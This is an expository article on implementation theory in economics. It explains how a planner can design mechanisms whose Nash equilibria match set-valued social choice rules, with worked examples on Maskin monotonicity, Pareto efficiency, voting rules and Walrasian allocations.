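# Implementing Social Choice Rules That Allow Several Outcomes

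## The planner's problem and the concepts it needs

A planner, or mechanism designer, sets the rules of an interaction without knowing what the participants, called agents, want. Implementation theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies whether the planner can choose rules that lead self-interested agents to outcomes that meet a given standard. The standard often allows several outcomes. For example, there are many efficient ways to divide a stock of goods, and a vote can end in a tie.

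Three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Carla, share an empty plot, and a town official must turn it into an orchard, a playground or a car park. She will accept any use unless all three neighbours prefer the same alternative. Suppose all three rank the car park last, Ana and Carla rank the orchard first, and Ben ranks the playground first. The official would accept the orchard or the playground but reject the car park, since all three prefer the orchard to it. Now suppose Ben instead ranks the car park first, the orchard second and the playground last. The car park becomes acceptable because it is Ben's first choice, and the playground becomes unacceptable because all three now prefer the orchard to it. The official would accept two uses in each situation, but not the same two, and she cannot observe which situation she is in.

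### Rules that return sets

A *state*, written θ, is a full description of all the agents' preferences. Call the neighbours' first situation θ and the second θ′. The agents know the state but the planner does not, a strong assumption that suits small groups best. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano 2003) gives the example of a homeowner and a building contractor who both know exactly what went wrong during a renovation, while a court cannot verify it. The two parties can design the rules themselves, with no outside planner, and leave the court to enforce them.

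An *outcome* is anything the planner could choose, such as a use for the plot, a candidate, or an allocation of goods with payments attached. In *Implementation Theory*, Maskin and Sjöström (2002) keep the set of feasible outcomes the same at every state, so only preferences vary. A *social choice correspondence* F gives each state θ a non-empty set F(θ) of acceptable outcomes. The official's rule, usually called the weak Pareto correspondence, gives F(θ) = {orchard, playground} and F(θ′) = {orchard, car park}. An outcome is *F-optimal* at θ if it belongs to F(θ). A *social choice function* is a correspondence that gives exactly one outcome at every state.

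### Mechanisms, games and equilibria

If the official knew the state, she could order one of the acceptable uses. Because she doesn't, she has to get the information from people who care about what she does with it. A *mechanism* consists of a set of messages for each agent and a rule that turns every message profile (one message from each agent) into an outcome. Agents' preferences are not part of the mechanism but affect how they play it, so one mechanism induces a different game at each state, with the same messages and outcomes but different rankings of those outcomes.

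A message profile is a *pure Nash equilibrium* at θ if no agent can get an outcome they prefer at θ by changing only their own message.

Suppose the official asks each neighbour to name the state and goes with the majority. She builds the orchard if the majority names θ and the car park if it names θ′. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, since one dissenter never changes the result. For the same reason, unanimously reporting the wrong state can also be an equilibrium. If the true state is θ and all three neighbours say θ′, the official builds the car park, which they all rank last, and none of them can prevent this alone. Maskin and Sjöström identify this as a general weakness of asking for the state and disregarding a lone dissenter. The scheme also has a defect that can arise only with a set-valued rule. The official would also accept the playground at θ, but no combination of answers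 leads to it.

Most proofs in the field use a second description of equilibrium. The *lower contour set* L_i(x, θ) contains the outcomes that agent i finds no better than x at θ, including x itself; the strict version contains only those that i finds worse than x. For Ben, the lower contour set of the orchard is {orchard, car park} at θ and {orchard, playground} at θ′. Agent i's *attainable set*, a term from Maskin and Sjöström, contains the outcomes that i can bring about by changing their own message while everyone else's messages stay fixed. A message profile that leads to x is a Nash equilibrium at θ exactly when each agent i's attainable set lies inside L_i(x, θ).

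When all three neighbours say θ′, each has the attainable set {car park}, which lies inside everyone's lower contour set of the car park in every state. The bad outcome therefore remains an equilibrium however preferences change. Maskin monotonicity, the central test of the theory, compares lower contour sets between states.

### Full implementation in a two-agent game

Write NE(θ) for the set of outcomes that the pure Nash equilibria of a mechanism produce at θ. The mechanism *fully implements* F if

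NE(θ) = F(θ) at every state θ.

Corchón (2007), in *The Theory of Implementation*, describes the mechanism as the unknown in this equation and splits the equality into two inclusions. The first, F(θ) ⊆ NE(θ), means that every acceptable outcome is an equilibrium outcome. The second, NE(θ) ⊆ F(θ), means that every equilibrium outcome is acceptable. The official's majority scheme violates both at θ. For a social choice function, the first inclusion follows almost automatically from the second, because if an equilibrium exists, its outcome must be the single acceptable one. For a set-valued rule, the first inclusion is a separate requirement, which weak implementation drops.

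Eric Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), gives a small example of successful implementation. An energy authority must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob, and wants one that both rank first or second. Maskin uses two states, and exactly one source qualifies in each. This report adds the third state below, which makes the rule set-valued.

| State | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Acceptable |
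|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |
| 3 | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | oil and gas |

If only the first two states are possible, the authority might ask both consumers to name the state, choose oil or gas accordingly if they agree, and toss a coin between the two if they disagree. Maskin shows that this fails because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and so always says "state 2", while Bob prefers oil to gas in both and so always says "state 1". A coin toss therefore always determines the source, and the result is wrong half the time.

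In Maskin's better mechanism, which does not mention states, Alice chooses Top or Bottom, Bob chooses Left or Right, and the authority reads the outcome from a table.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas, so Left is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power, so she responds to Left with Top, and the only equilibrium outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice prefers nuclear power to oil and gas to coal, so Bottom is better for her whatever Bob does. Bob prefers gas to nuclear power, so he responds to Bottom with Right, and the only equilibrium outcome is gas.

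The mechanism has two equilibria at the added state 3. Top and Left gives oil, which Alice could change only to nuclear power and Bob only to coal, and each of them prefers oil. Bottom and Right gives gas, which Alice could change only to coal and Bob only to nuclear power, and each of them prefers gas. The other two cells are not equilibria, because Alice would switch rows to get gas instead of coal, or oil instead of nuclear power. So NE(3) = {oil, gas}, which is exactly the acceptable set, and the mechanism fully implements the rule over all three states.

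The equality does not determine which equilibrium the consumers play. At state 3 Alice prefers oil and Bob prefers gas. If each aims for their preferred outcome, Alice plays Top, Bob plays Right, and the result is coal. This is not a failure under the definition, because Top and Right do not form an equilibrium. In a *mixed equilibrium*, agents may choose their messages at random, and each agent's probabilities are a best reply to those of the others. State 3 has a mixed equilibrium in which both consumers randomize and all four energy sources, including coal and nuclear power, occur with positive probability. The mechanism therefore implements the rule in pure Nash equilibrium, but not when mixed equilibria also count.

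### Rankings and lotteries

When agents play at random, they face *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A planner may also build lotteries into the mechanism, as the authority did with its coin. *Ordinal* preferences only rank outcomes, so they usually do not determine how an agent compares lotteries.

At θ, Ben ranks the playground above the orchard and the orchard above the car park. This ranking doesn't determine whether he would choose the orchard for certain or an even chance of the playground or the car park. If his utilities for playground, orchard and car park are 1, 0.4 and 0, the lottery is worth 0.5 to him and he takes it. If they are 1, 0.8 and 0, he takes the orchard. *Expected utility* theory, the standard model of such choices, weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds these up, so it depends on more than the order of the utilities.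 Serrano notes that any increasing transformation of an agent's utility scale leaves the results unchanged when there are no lotteries, but only a change of unit and zero point does when there are. Where lotteries matter, two states can therefore differ even if every agent ranks the outcomes the same way in both.

Serrano calls a rule ordinal if its choice differs between two states only when some agent has reversed their ranking of some pair of outcomes. The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of utilities, is not ordinal, because Ben's liking for the playground can grow until the sum favours it without changing anyone's ranking. The pure Nash equilibria of a mechanism without lotteries would stay the same, so no such mechanism can implement that rule. The weak Pareto correspondence is ordinal, and Maskin and Sjöström report that with at least three agents some mechanism implements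 it in Nash equilibrium. Ana, Ben and Carla's official can therefore succeed, though she needs a better mechanism than the majority vote.

### Where the problem came from

Leonid Hurwicz gave the field its framework. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system of messages with a fixed rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages, and in 1972 he added incentive compatibility, the requirement that honest reporting be in each participant's own interest (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). Work in the 1970s showed that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also arise as the honest equilibrium of a mechanism that simply asks agents for their private information. This result, the revelation principle, leaves open whether the simpler mechanism has other, worse equilibria. Maskin gave the first general answer in 1977. In the autobiographical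 note *Eric S. Maskin*, he recalls that he struggled with the question for most of a year in Cambridge and left the paper unpublished for twenty years because everyone already knew the working paper.

In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, Maskin (1999) defines a rule that assigns a subset of the alternatives to each preference profile. He had good reason to allow several outcomes, because the standards that economists most wanted to implement are set-valued. Efficiency rules out waste but does not settle who gets what. The core contains every allocation that no group of agents could improve on by dealing only among themselves. An allocation is Walrasian if, at some prices, it gives each consumer the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and an economy may have several such allocations. A matching of students to schools is stable if no student and school would both prefer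 each other to what they have, and there may be several stable matchings. Set-valued rules are still central to the subject. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) describes a large part of the literature as an effort to deal with them, and Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano (2025), in *Rationalizable Incentives*, take efficiency as their leading example of a set-valued goal for agents with private information.

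### The order of work

A planner who starts from a set-valued rule must first decide what the set means. "I would accept either" can mean that both outcomes must be possible or only that neither would be a mistake. She can then test the correspondence for Maskin monotonicity, one outcome at a time, and consider whether it would be easier to break the ties in advance and implement a function. If the correspondence passes the test, she can build the mechanism, turning to more exact conditions where the standard theorem does not apply.

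The conditions so far consider only pure Nash equilibria and assume that every agent knows the state. They change if the planner also considers mixed equilibria, if she replaces equilibrium with rationalizable play, where agents need only a reasonable belief to justify what they do, or if agents have private information. If a rule fails the conditions, she can still, for example, enlarge the set of acceptable outcomes, choose another solution concept, or settle for an acceptable outcome with probability close to one.

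## Deciding what a set-valued goal asks for

When the official accepts both the orchard and the playground at θ, she may be indifferent between them. She may instead think that the neighbours should choose between two efficient uses, and want both to remain available to them. Or she may prefer the orchard and merely tolerate the playground. F(θ) is the same set in each case, but a mechanism that serves one of these aims may fail another. The theory does not specify her aim. Corchón remarks that it is agnostic about whose objectives F expresses, which could be those of a democratic society, a dictator or a benevolent planner.

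### Partial, weak and full implementation

A mechanism *partially implements* F if at every state at least one equilibrium outcome belongs to F(θ). It *weakly implements* F if at every state an equilibrium exists and all equilibrium outcomes belong to F(θ). It *fully implements* F if at every state the set of equilibrium outcomes, NE(θ), equals F(θ). The table shows the results of these tests at a state θ where F(θ) = {orchard, playground}.

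| Equilibrium outcomes at θ | Partial | Weak | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| orchard, playground | yes | yes | yes |
| orchard | yes | yes | no |
| orchard, playground, car park | yes | no | no |
| car park | no | no | no |
| none | no | no | no |

An official who likes every outcome in the set equally well needs only weak implementation. An official who wants the neighbours to decide needs full implementation, because if the orchard were the only equilibrium outcome, she would have made the choice for them.

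Weak implementation fits less well when the official merely tolerates the playground, because it allows the playground to be the only equilibrium outcome. If she prefers the orchard, she should first try a smaller rule that leaves the playground out at θ. She can return to the larger set if no mechanism implements the smaller one. She might also tolerate the playground only as the result of somebody's mistake. In *Safe Implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2023) separate accepting an outcome in equilibrium from accepting it after a mistake. Besides F, they give the planner an "acceptability correspondence", which lists the outcomes she would tolerate when an agent departs from equilibrium.

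Partial implementation does not match any of these attitudes. A planner who accepts it is predicting that the agents will play a good equilibrium when bad ones also exist.

Papers define implementation differently. *The Implementability of Liberalism* (2025) follows Maskin in defining Nash implementation as requiring that the equilibrium outcomes be exactly the desirable ones. Gavan and Penta introduce implementation theory as a search for mechanisms whose equilibrium outcomes all lie within the correspondence, which is weak implementation. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, who write about functions, use "full" only to contrast with partial implementation. This causes no confusion for functions, because weak and full implementation coincide when F(θ) has only one member. Kunimoto and Serrano (2016), in *Rationalizable Implementation of Correspondences*, observe that the same holds when rationalizable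 play replaces Nash equilibrium. Partial implementation is a weaker requirement even for functions.

A mechanism weakly implements a correspondence F exactly when it fully implements some *sub-correspondence* of F, meaning a rule G for which G(θ) is a non-empty subset of F(θ) at every state θ. Maskin and Sjöström credit this equivalence to Thomson's *Concepts of Implementation* (1996). If a mechanism weakly implements F, its set of equilibrium outcomes NE(θ) is a non-empty subset of F(θ) at every state, so the mechanism fully implements the sub-correspondence G = NE. Conversely, a mechanism that fully implements a sub-correspondence of F always has an equilibrium and never has an equilibrium outcome outside F(θ), so it weakly implements F.

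The official's rule has nine sub-correspondences over her two states, because {orchard, playground} and {orchard, car park} have three non-empty subsets each. She can weakly implement the rule if some mechanism fully implements at least one of the nine. One of them selects only the orchard in both states, so if θ and θ′ are the only possible states, she can build an orchard without asking anyone.

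### Why one good equilibrium is easy to get

With three or more agents who know the state, partial implementation is easy. Palfrey (1995) proves this in *Implementation Theory* for any social choice function f, using what he calls the agreement mechanism. Each agent reports a complete preference profile. If all the agents, or all but one, report the same profile, the planner carries out the outcome that f assigns to it. Otherwise she carries out an outcome she fixed in advance. As in the official's majority scheme, a lone dissenter cannot change the outcome, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium. A planner with a set-valued rule can pick one acceptable outcome at each state and use the same mechanism.

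Palfrey adds that agents could just name an outcome. Then every outcome is an equilibrium outcome at every state, because no single agent can change the result of a unanimous vote. The mechanism therefore makes all the members of F(θ) reachable, along with the outcomes the planner wants to avoid. Reachability alone is as easy to achieve as partial implementation, but excluding the other outcomes is harder.

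With two agents, there may be no mechanism with even one good equilibrium, because the planner cannot tell which of two conflicting reports is false. Suppose Ana ranks the possible uses orchard, playground, car park. Ben's ranking is playground, car park, orchard in the first case and car park, playground, orchard in the second. The planner wants the orchard in the first case and the playground in the second. Now suppose Ana reports the first case and Ben reports the second. If the first case is true, Ben is lying and must not gain from it, so the planner has to build the orchard, which he ranks last. If the second case is true, Ana is lying, so the planner has to build something she likes no better than the playground, which rules out the orchard. No outcome meets both requirements. Richer messages do not help, because any mechanism must still specify an outcome for when Ana plays her equilibrium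 strategy for the first case and Ben plays his for the second.

Bad equilibria matter more when they are more plausible. Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, consider an odd number of voters who choose between two options by simple majority. Sincere voting is an equilibrium and selects the majority's favourite. Unanimous votes for the other option are also an equilibrium, but this requires some people to vote against their own preference, and Kirneva and Nuñez report a common belief that this rarely happens. A planner might reasonably settle for partial implementation in this case. A bad equilibrium is more plausible under a turnout quorum. If one option wins whenever too many people abstain, a minority that favours it can win by staying at home, even though everyone who votes does so sincerely.

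### Acceptable game forms

Efficiency was an early test of weak implementation. Schmeidler and Hurwicz (1978), in *Construction of Outcome Functions Guaranteeing Existence and Pareto Optimality of Nash Equilibria*, asked whether a game form (another name for a mechanism) can have a Nash equilibrium at every preference profile and only Pareto optimal equilibrium outcomes, without making one agent a dictator. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Peleg and Peters (2010) call a game form *acceptable* if it has both equilibrium properties. Such a game form weakly implements the Pareto rule, but many efficient outcomes may never occur in equilibrium.

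Schmeidler and Hurwicz found that such non-dictatorial game forms exist for more than two persons if nobody is ever indifferent between outcomes, or if the planner asks only for weak Pareto optimality, the official's standard, which rejects an outcome only when everyone prefers the same alternative. An argument in Maskin and Sjöström shows why they needed one of these conditions. At θ, Ana and Carla like the orchard best and Ben prefers the playground. Suppose the orchard is an equilibrium outcome there. Now suppose the only change is that Ana and Carla become indifferent between the orchard and the playground. Nobody has a new reason to deviate, so the orchard is still an equilibrium outcome, yet the playground is now better for Ben and worse for nobody. If the playground is the equilibrium outcome at θ, the same argument works when Ben and Carla become indifferent and Ana still prefers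 the orchard.

With two people the answer is no, even for weak Pareto optimality, if every strict ranking is possible. Maskin and Sjöström's two-step proof starts with a mechanism for Ana and Ben that always has an equilibrium and never has an inefficient one.

1. For each outcome, one of the two can bring it about whatever message the other sends. Suppose this fails for the orchard. Then Ana has a message that keeps Ben from reaching the orchard, and Ben has one that does the same to Ana. If they send these messages, they get something else, say the car park. In a state where both rank the orchard first and the car park second, neither can improve on the car park, so it is an equilibrium outcome although both prefer the orchard.
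2. The same person has this power over every outcome. If Ana could always bring about the orchard and Ben the playground, no equilibrium would exist when each of them ranks their own outcome first, because at least one of them would always want to deviate.

One of them can therefore always obtain any outcome, which makes that person a dictator. The argument never requires every efficient outcome to occur, so weak implementation does not avoid this result.

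Babichenko and Schulman (2018), in *Pareto Efficient Nash Implementation Via Approval Voting*, avoid this result by using lotteries and allowing a small loss of efficiency. In their two-player version of approval voting, each player approves any set of alternatives. The mechanism then picks at random from the alternatives both approve or, if there are none, from those either approves. Suppose four alternatives give the players utilities (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.9, 0.9) and (2/3, 2/3). If one player approves the first and fourth and the other approves the second and fourth, the fourth wins. This is an equilibrium even though both prefer the third, because adding the third to one player's approvals has no effect unless the other also approves it.

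With a small probability δ, Babichenko and Schulman's revised mechanism draws from all the alternatives that at least one player approves, even when both players approve some alternative. This gives each player a reason to approve the third alternative regardless of what the other does. When utilities range from 0 to 1, the mechanism always has a pure equilibrium, and no alternative is better for both players than an equilibrium outcome by more than δ.

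Larger groups face other limits. Dutta (1984), in *Effectivity Functions and Acceptable Game Forms*, shows that no acceptable game form can also guarantee a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of agents can gain by changing their messages together. Jordan (1983), in *Acceptable Versus Straightforward Game Forms*, gives a decision problem in which a planner can have efficient Nash equilibria or efficient equilibria in dominant strategies (messages that are best whatever the others do), but not both unless she appoints a dictator.

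### Whether every acceptable outcome should be reachable

The standard definition requires more than an indifferent planner needs. The official who builds an orchard without asking anyone loses nothing by her own standards, although the neighbours can never get the playground. Requiring that every acceptable outcome be reachable therefore needs some justification other than how she values the outcomes.

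Fairness is one possible reason to want full implementation. At θ, Ana and Carla like the orchard best, and Ben likes the playground best. An official who always picks the orchard there always decides against Ben. Full implementation makes the playground possible but not necessarily likely, because the neighbours may play the orchard equilibrium every time. If the official cares about equal treatment and her rule permits lotteries, tossing a coin would serve her better.

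A stronger argument concerns who makes the selection. Suppose the town council sets F and the official only designs the mechanism. Weak implementation lets her replace the council's rule with any sub-correspondence she likes, and nobody may notice, since every result is acceptable to the council. Requiring NE(θ) to equal F(θ) removes this discretion. She can still influence the outcome through how she presents the game, and Maskin and Sjöström report that in experiments even the labels on the strategies affect how people play. The argument still permits selection, since the official could ask the council to adopt a smaller rule and then fully implement that one.

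Theorists also have their own reason to prefer the equality. Weakly implementing F means fully implementing a sub-correspondence of F, so a theory of full implementation covers both, and its conditions apply directly to the rule at hand, with no need to look for a suitable smaller rule. Corchón also likes the resemblance to the two welfare theorems of economics, which state that competitive equilibria are efficient and that any efficient allocation can arise as a competitive equilibrium after a suitable redistribution of endowments. These are good reasons to organise research around full implementation, but they give an indifferent planner no reason to reject a mechanism that only weakly implements her rule.

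*Irresolute mechanism design* takes the planner's indifference a step further. Suppose Ana ranks the uses orchard, playground, car park; Ben ranks them playground, car park, orchard; and Carla ranks them car park, orchard, playground. Each use is one neighbour's first choice, another's second and another's last, so a rule that treats people and uses alike must accept all three. The standard definition then requires all three to be equilibrium outcomes. The paper argues that if an equilibrium only predicts what will happen, the planner could equally well require the game to have no equilibrium in a state like this, which lets her implement goals that she could not implement under other concepts. An indifferent planner has little reason to object, since every outcome is acceptable there, but a planner who wants the agents to decide would have no account of how they do it.

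What counts as a reachable outcome becomes ambiguous once agents may randomize. Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, still require equilibrium outcomes and accepted outcomes to coincide, but an accepted outcome need not come from a pure equilibrium. A correspondence also specifies the accepted outcomes for each state separately, so it cannot require, for example, that the playground be chosen at θ only if the car park is chosen at θ′. This limitation matters when agents have private information.

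### Larger and smaller rules

Full implementability does not pass from a rule to the rules inside it or around it. Consider three rules for the plot, each of which contains the one before:

- accept only the orchard, at every state;
- accept the orchard and also any use with the most first choices;
- accept all three uses at every state.

The official implements the smallest rule by building an orchard. To implement the largest, she asks each neighbour to name a use and builds whatever at least two of them name, or an orchard if no two agree. This works because any unanimous vote is then an equilibrium.

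No mechanism fully implements the middle rule. Suppose Ana ranks the playground first, Ben ranks the orchard first, then the playground, then the car park, and Carla ranks the car park first, then the orchard, then the playground. Each use is one person's first choice, so the rule accepts all three, and a mechanism that fully implements it must have an equilibrium that leads to the playground. Now suppose Carla moves the orchard above the car park. The orchard then has two first choices, so the rule accepts only the orchard. But nobody's ranking of the playground against either other use has changed, so the playground equilibrium is still an equilibrium, even though the official now rejects the playground.

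The middle rule is still weakly implementable because it contains the smallest one. Weak implementability always carries over to larger rules, but not always to smaller ones. For example, the plurality rule picks the alternatives with the most first places. With strict rankings, every plurality winner is weakly Pareto optimal, so the plurality rule lies inside the weak Pareto correspondence, which some mechanism fully implements for three or more agents. But Maskin and Sjöström report that no mechanism implements the plurality rule even weakly when there are at least three alternatives and agents may have any strict ranking.

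## Testing the correspondence outcome by outcome

No mechanism fully implements the rule that accepts the orchard and every use with the most first choices, because an equilibrium that leads to the playground in one state can remain an equilibrium in another state where the rule rejects the playground. Maskin developed a general test for this kind of failure, now called Maskin monotonicity.

### The condition and why it is necessary

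A correspondence F is *Maskin monotonic* if, for all states θ and θ′ and every outcome x in F(θ),

L_i(x, θ) ⊆ L_i(x, θ′) for every agent i implies x ∈ F(θ′).

An outcome x *falls* for an agent between θ and θ′ if some outcome that the agent found no better than x at θ is strictly better than x for that agent at θ′. If a Maskin monotonic rule selects x at θ and x falls for no agent, the rule also selects x at θ′. x falls if an outcome y that was as good as x becomes better, but not if y was worse than x and becomes equally good, because y then stays in the lower contour set of x.

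Every fully implementable correspondence is Maskin monotonic. To prove this, suppose a mechanism fully implements F, x belongs to F(θ), and no agent ranks x lower relative to any other outcome in θ′ than in θ.

1. Since F(θ) ⊆ NE(θ), some message profile m is a pure Nash equilibrium at θ and leads to x.
2. At m, each agent's attainable set lies inside L_i(x, θ), because otherwise that agent would deviate.
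3. The mechanism is the same at θ′, so the attainable sets are too. Since L_i(x, θ) ⊆ L_i(x, θ′), each of them also lies inside L_i(x, θ′).
4. So m is a Nash equilibrium at θ′ as well, and x belongs to NE(θ′).
5. Since NE(θ′) ⊆ F(θ′), x belongs to F(θ′).

Steps 2 to 4 hold for any mechanism. As Maskin and Sjöström put it, the Nash equilibrium outcomes of every mechanism form a monotonic correspondence. But step 1 requires the mechanism to deliver x at θ, which weak implementation does not guarantee. A weakly implementable rule can therefore fail the test, as the rule that sometimes accepts the playground does.

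Passing the test does not guarantee that a rule is implementable. With three or more agents, a Maskin monotonic rule is implementable if it also satisfies no-veto power, meaning that it accepts any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank top.

### Running the test

The condition is easier to check in its contrapositive form. If x belongs to F(θ) but not to F(θ′), some agent must find x at least as good as some outcome y at θ but strictly prefer y to x at θ′. Serrano calls this a preference reversal around x.

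1. List every triple (θ, x, θ′) for which x is in F(θ) but not in F(θ′).
2. For each triple, look for one agent and one outcome y with a reversal.
3. Reject F if any triple has no reversal.

The energy authority's rule accepts oil in state 1, gas in state 2 and both in state 3. Any outcome accepted in state 1 or 2 is also accepted in state 3, so only four triples need checking.

| From state | Outcome that drops out | To state | Agent who reverses | Outcome that overtakes it |
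|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | oil | 2 | Alice | nuclear |
| 3 | oil | 2 | Alice | nuclear |
| 2 | gas | 1 | Bob | nuclear |
| 3 | gas | 1 | Bob | nuclear |

The authority never wants nuclear power, but its two-by-two mechanism relies on it. When Bob plays Left, Alice can replace oil with nuclear power by switching to Bottom. She wants to do so in state 2 but not in states 1 and 3, so the oil equilibrium fails only in state 2. Bob can likewise replace gas with nuclear power when Alice plays Bottom. Every mechanism that fully implements a rule needs such an option whenever the rule selects an outcome in one state but not in another. At least one agent must be able to replace that outcome with one that the agent finds no better in the first state but prefers in the second.

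The table also shows why the test treats the members of F(θ) separately. In state 3, oil and gas each have their own equilibrium. If the state changes to 1, an agent turns against gas, which breaks the gas equilibrium but leaves the oil equilibrium in place.

For the same reason, a single member can sink the whole rule. Mezzetti and Renou give an example with two agents and four outcomes.

| State | Agent 1's ranking | Agent 2's ranking | Accepted |
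|---|---|---|---|
| θ | b, a, c, d | c, a, b, d | a |
| θ′ | a, d, c, b | c, d, a, b | a, b, c, d |

When the state changes from θ′ to θ, the rule stops selecting b, c and d. Agent 1 ranks c above b at θ′ and below it at θ, which justifies dropping c. Agent 1 also moves d from second place to last, which justifies dropping d. But both agents rank b last at θ′, so b cannot fall in either ranking, and the rule fails the test. In any equilibrium that led to b at θ′, neither agent could reach another outcome by deviating, so the same strategies would be an equilibrium in every state.

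Kunimoto and Serrano call Maskin monotonicity a "pointwise" condition because it applies to one outcome at a time. The conditions for mixed equilibria and for rationalizable play instead involve comparing whole sets of accepted outcomes.

A planner who needs only weak implementation can delete b from the accepted set at θ′. The smaller rule, which accepts a at θ and a, c and d at θ′, is Maskin monotonic. Maskin and Sjöström show that deleting every accepted outcome that lacks a reversal produces the largest Maskin monotonic sub-correspondence, as long as every state keeps at least one outcome. If some state loses all its accepted outcomes, no sub-correspondence is Maskin monotonic and the rule cannot be weakly implemented.

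Two shortcuts help when there are many states. An outcome that everyone ranks last cannot fall in anyone's ranking, so a rule that accepts it in such a state must accept it in every state. An outcome that everyone ranks first at θ′ cannot have fallen in the change to θ′, so a rule that accepts it in any state must accept it at θ′. But seven voters with strict rankings of three candidates already produce 279,936 states, so although one triple without a reversal is enough to reject a rule, showing that a rule passes usually takes a general proof.

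The planner should also decide whether lotteries count as outcomes. Kunimoto and Serrano let y be a lottery, which makes reversals easier to find. For example, a change in Ben's utilities can make him prefer an even chance of the playground or the car park to the orchard, even if his ranking of the three uses stays the same. If the planner can use lotteries in her mechanism, this reversal can justify dropping the orchard.

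### Efficiency with and without ties

The weak Pareto correspondence passes the test for any set of possible states. Suppose x is weakly Pareto optimal at θ but not at θ′. Then there is an outcome y that every agent strictly prefers to x at θ′. Since x is weakly Pareto optimal at θ, at least one agent finds y no better than x there, and that agent's preference between x and y reverses at θ′.

The strong Pareto correspondence, which accepts exactly the Pareto optimal outcomes, fails this test. Suppose there are two outcomes and two agents. At θ, agent 1 prefers x to y and agent 2 prefers y to x, so both outcomes are Pareto optimal. At θ′, agent 1 is indifferent and agent 2's preferences are unchanged. Now y is better for agent 2 and no worse for agent 1, so x is no longer Pareto optimal. But agent 1's lower contour set of x is {x, y} in both states, and agent 2's is {x} in both. An equilibrium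 that leads to x at θ therefore still leads to x at θ′, where the rule excludes it.

The proof for weak Pareto fails here because agent 1 no longer has to prefer y. If agents are never indifferent between outcomes, the two correspondences are identical and both pass the test.

Authors who disagree about whether "the Pareto correspondence" is monotonic are often defining it differently. Serrano defines efficiency in the weak sense and says that the rule accepting all efficient alternatives is monotonic in any environment. Mezzetti and Renou report that the strong version is not monotonic, although it satisfies set-monotonicity, their weaker condition for implementation in mixed equilibrium.

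### Voting rules

Under the plurality rule, a winner can lose even though no voter has turned against it. In this example, two of seven voters change their minds.

| Voters | Ranking at θ | Ranking at θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| 2 | c, b, a | b, c, a |
| **Winner** | **a, with 3 first places** | **b, with 4 first places** |

The two voters whose rankings change put a last in both states, and the other five voters' rankings stay the same. So a has not dropped in anyone's ranking, yet it loses at θ′. Letting the rule return a set of outcomes when there is a tie does not help, because neither state has a tie. The plurality rule accepts only one outcome in each state, so every sub-correspondence agrees with it at θ and θ′, and no mechanism implements the rule even weakly.

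The Borda rule uses the whole ranking, but it has the same defect. With three alternatives, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. Suppose three voters rank a, c, b and two rank b, c, a. Then a wins with 11 points, against 10 for c and 9 for b. Now suppose the first three voters swap b and c. They still rank a first, and a still has 11 points, but b now has 12 and wins.

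A third family of rules starts from pairwise majority votes. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other alternative in such votes, and a *Condorcet extension* is any rule that selects only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. In the state discussed earlier, Ana ranks the uses orchard, playground, car park; Ben ranks them playground, car park, orchard; and Carla ranks them car park, orchard, playground. The orchard beats the playground, the playground beats the car park, and the car park beats the orchard. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet extension must still select at least one of the three uses.

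Suppose the rule accepts the orchard. If Ana now moves the car park above the playground, the car park beats both other uses and becomes the only acceptable outcome. Ana still ranks the orchard first, so it has not dropped in anyone's ranking. If the rule accepts the playground, Ben can cause the same problem by swapping the car park and the orchard. If it accepts the car park, Carla can do so by swapping the orchard and the playground. Every Condorcet extension therefore fails when voters may have any strict ranking. This includes the Copeland rule, which compares alternatives by their records in the pairwise votes.

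These failures depend on which rankings are possible. With only two alternatives, majority rule passes, since an alternative can lose its majority only if some voter turns against it. *Preference domains and the monotonicity of Condorcet extensions* notes that Condorcet extensions are implementable if the possible rankings always produce a Condorcet winner. For the Borda rule, *Nash implementable domains for the Borda count* starts from domains that contain one ranking and its cyclic permutations, such as *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Only one of these rankings puts *a* first, so voters who like *a* best cannot swap *b* and *c*. The paper shows that the largest domains on which the Borda rule passes can be built from such cycles.

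A planner can use these results only if she has good reason to exclude the other rankings, which she rarely has in an election with open nominations.

### Walrasian allocations

Ana and Ben trade apples and bread. Ana starts with 1 apple and 5 loaves, and Ben with 3 apples and 1 loaf. For a bundle of a apples and b loaves, Ana's utility is a²b and Ben's is (a + 5)(b + 1). If an apple costs one loaf, Ana can afford any bundle with a + b = 6 and likes 4 apples and 2 loaves best. Ben can afford any bundle with a + b = 4 and likes 4 loaves and no apples best. These choices add up to the 4 apples and 6 loaves they started with, so the allocation is Walrasian.

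Now Ana likes apples more, and her utility becomes a⁵b. At the same price she would choose 5 apples and 1 loaf, but there are only 4 apples. No other price supports the old allocation, because her old bundle is worth the same as her initial goods only when an apple costs one loaf. The allocation is therefore no longer Walrasian.

Nevertheless, the outcome has not fallen in Ana's ranking of feasible outcomes. No feasible outcome gives her more than 4 apples. Any feasible bundle that she originally found no better than her 4 apples and 2 loaves satisfies a²b ≤ 32. Since a³ ≤ 64, it also satisfies a⁵b ≤ 2,048, which is the utility of her old bundle under her new preferences. The only bundles that have overtaken it contain more than 4 apples, and no mechanism can offer her those. Ben's preferences have not changed, so there is no reversal and the Walrasian correspondence fails the test.

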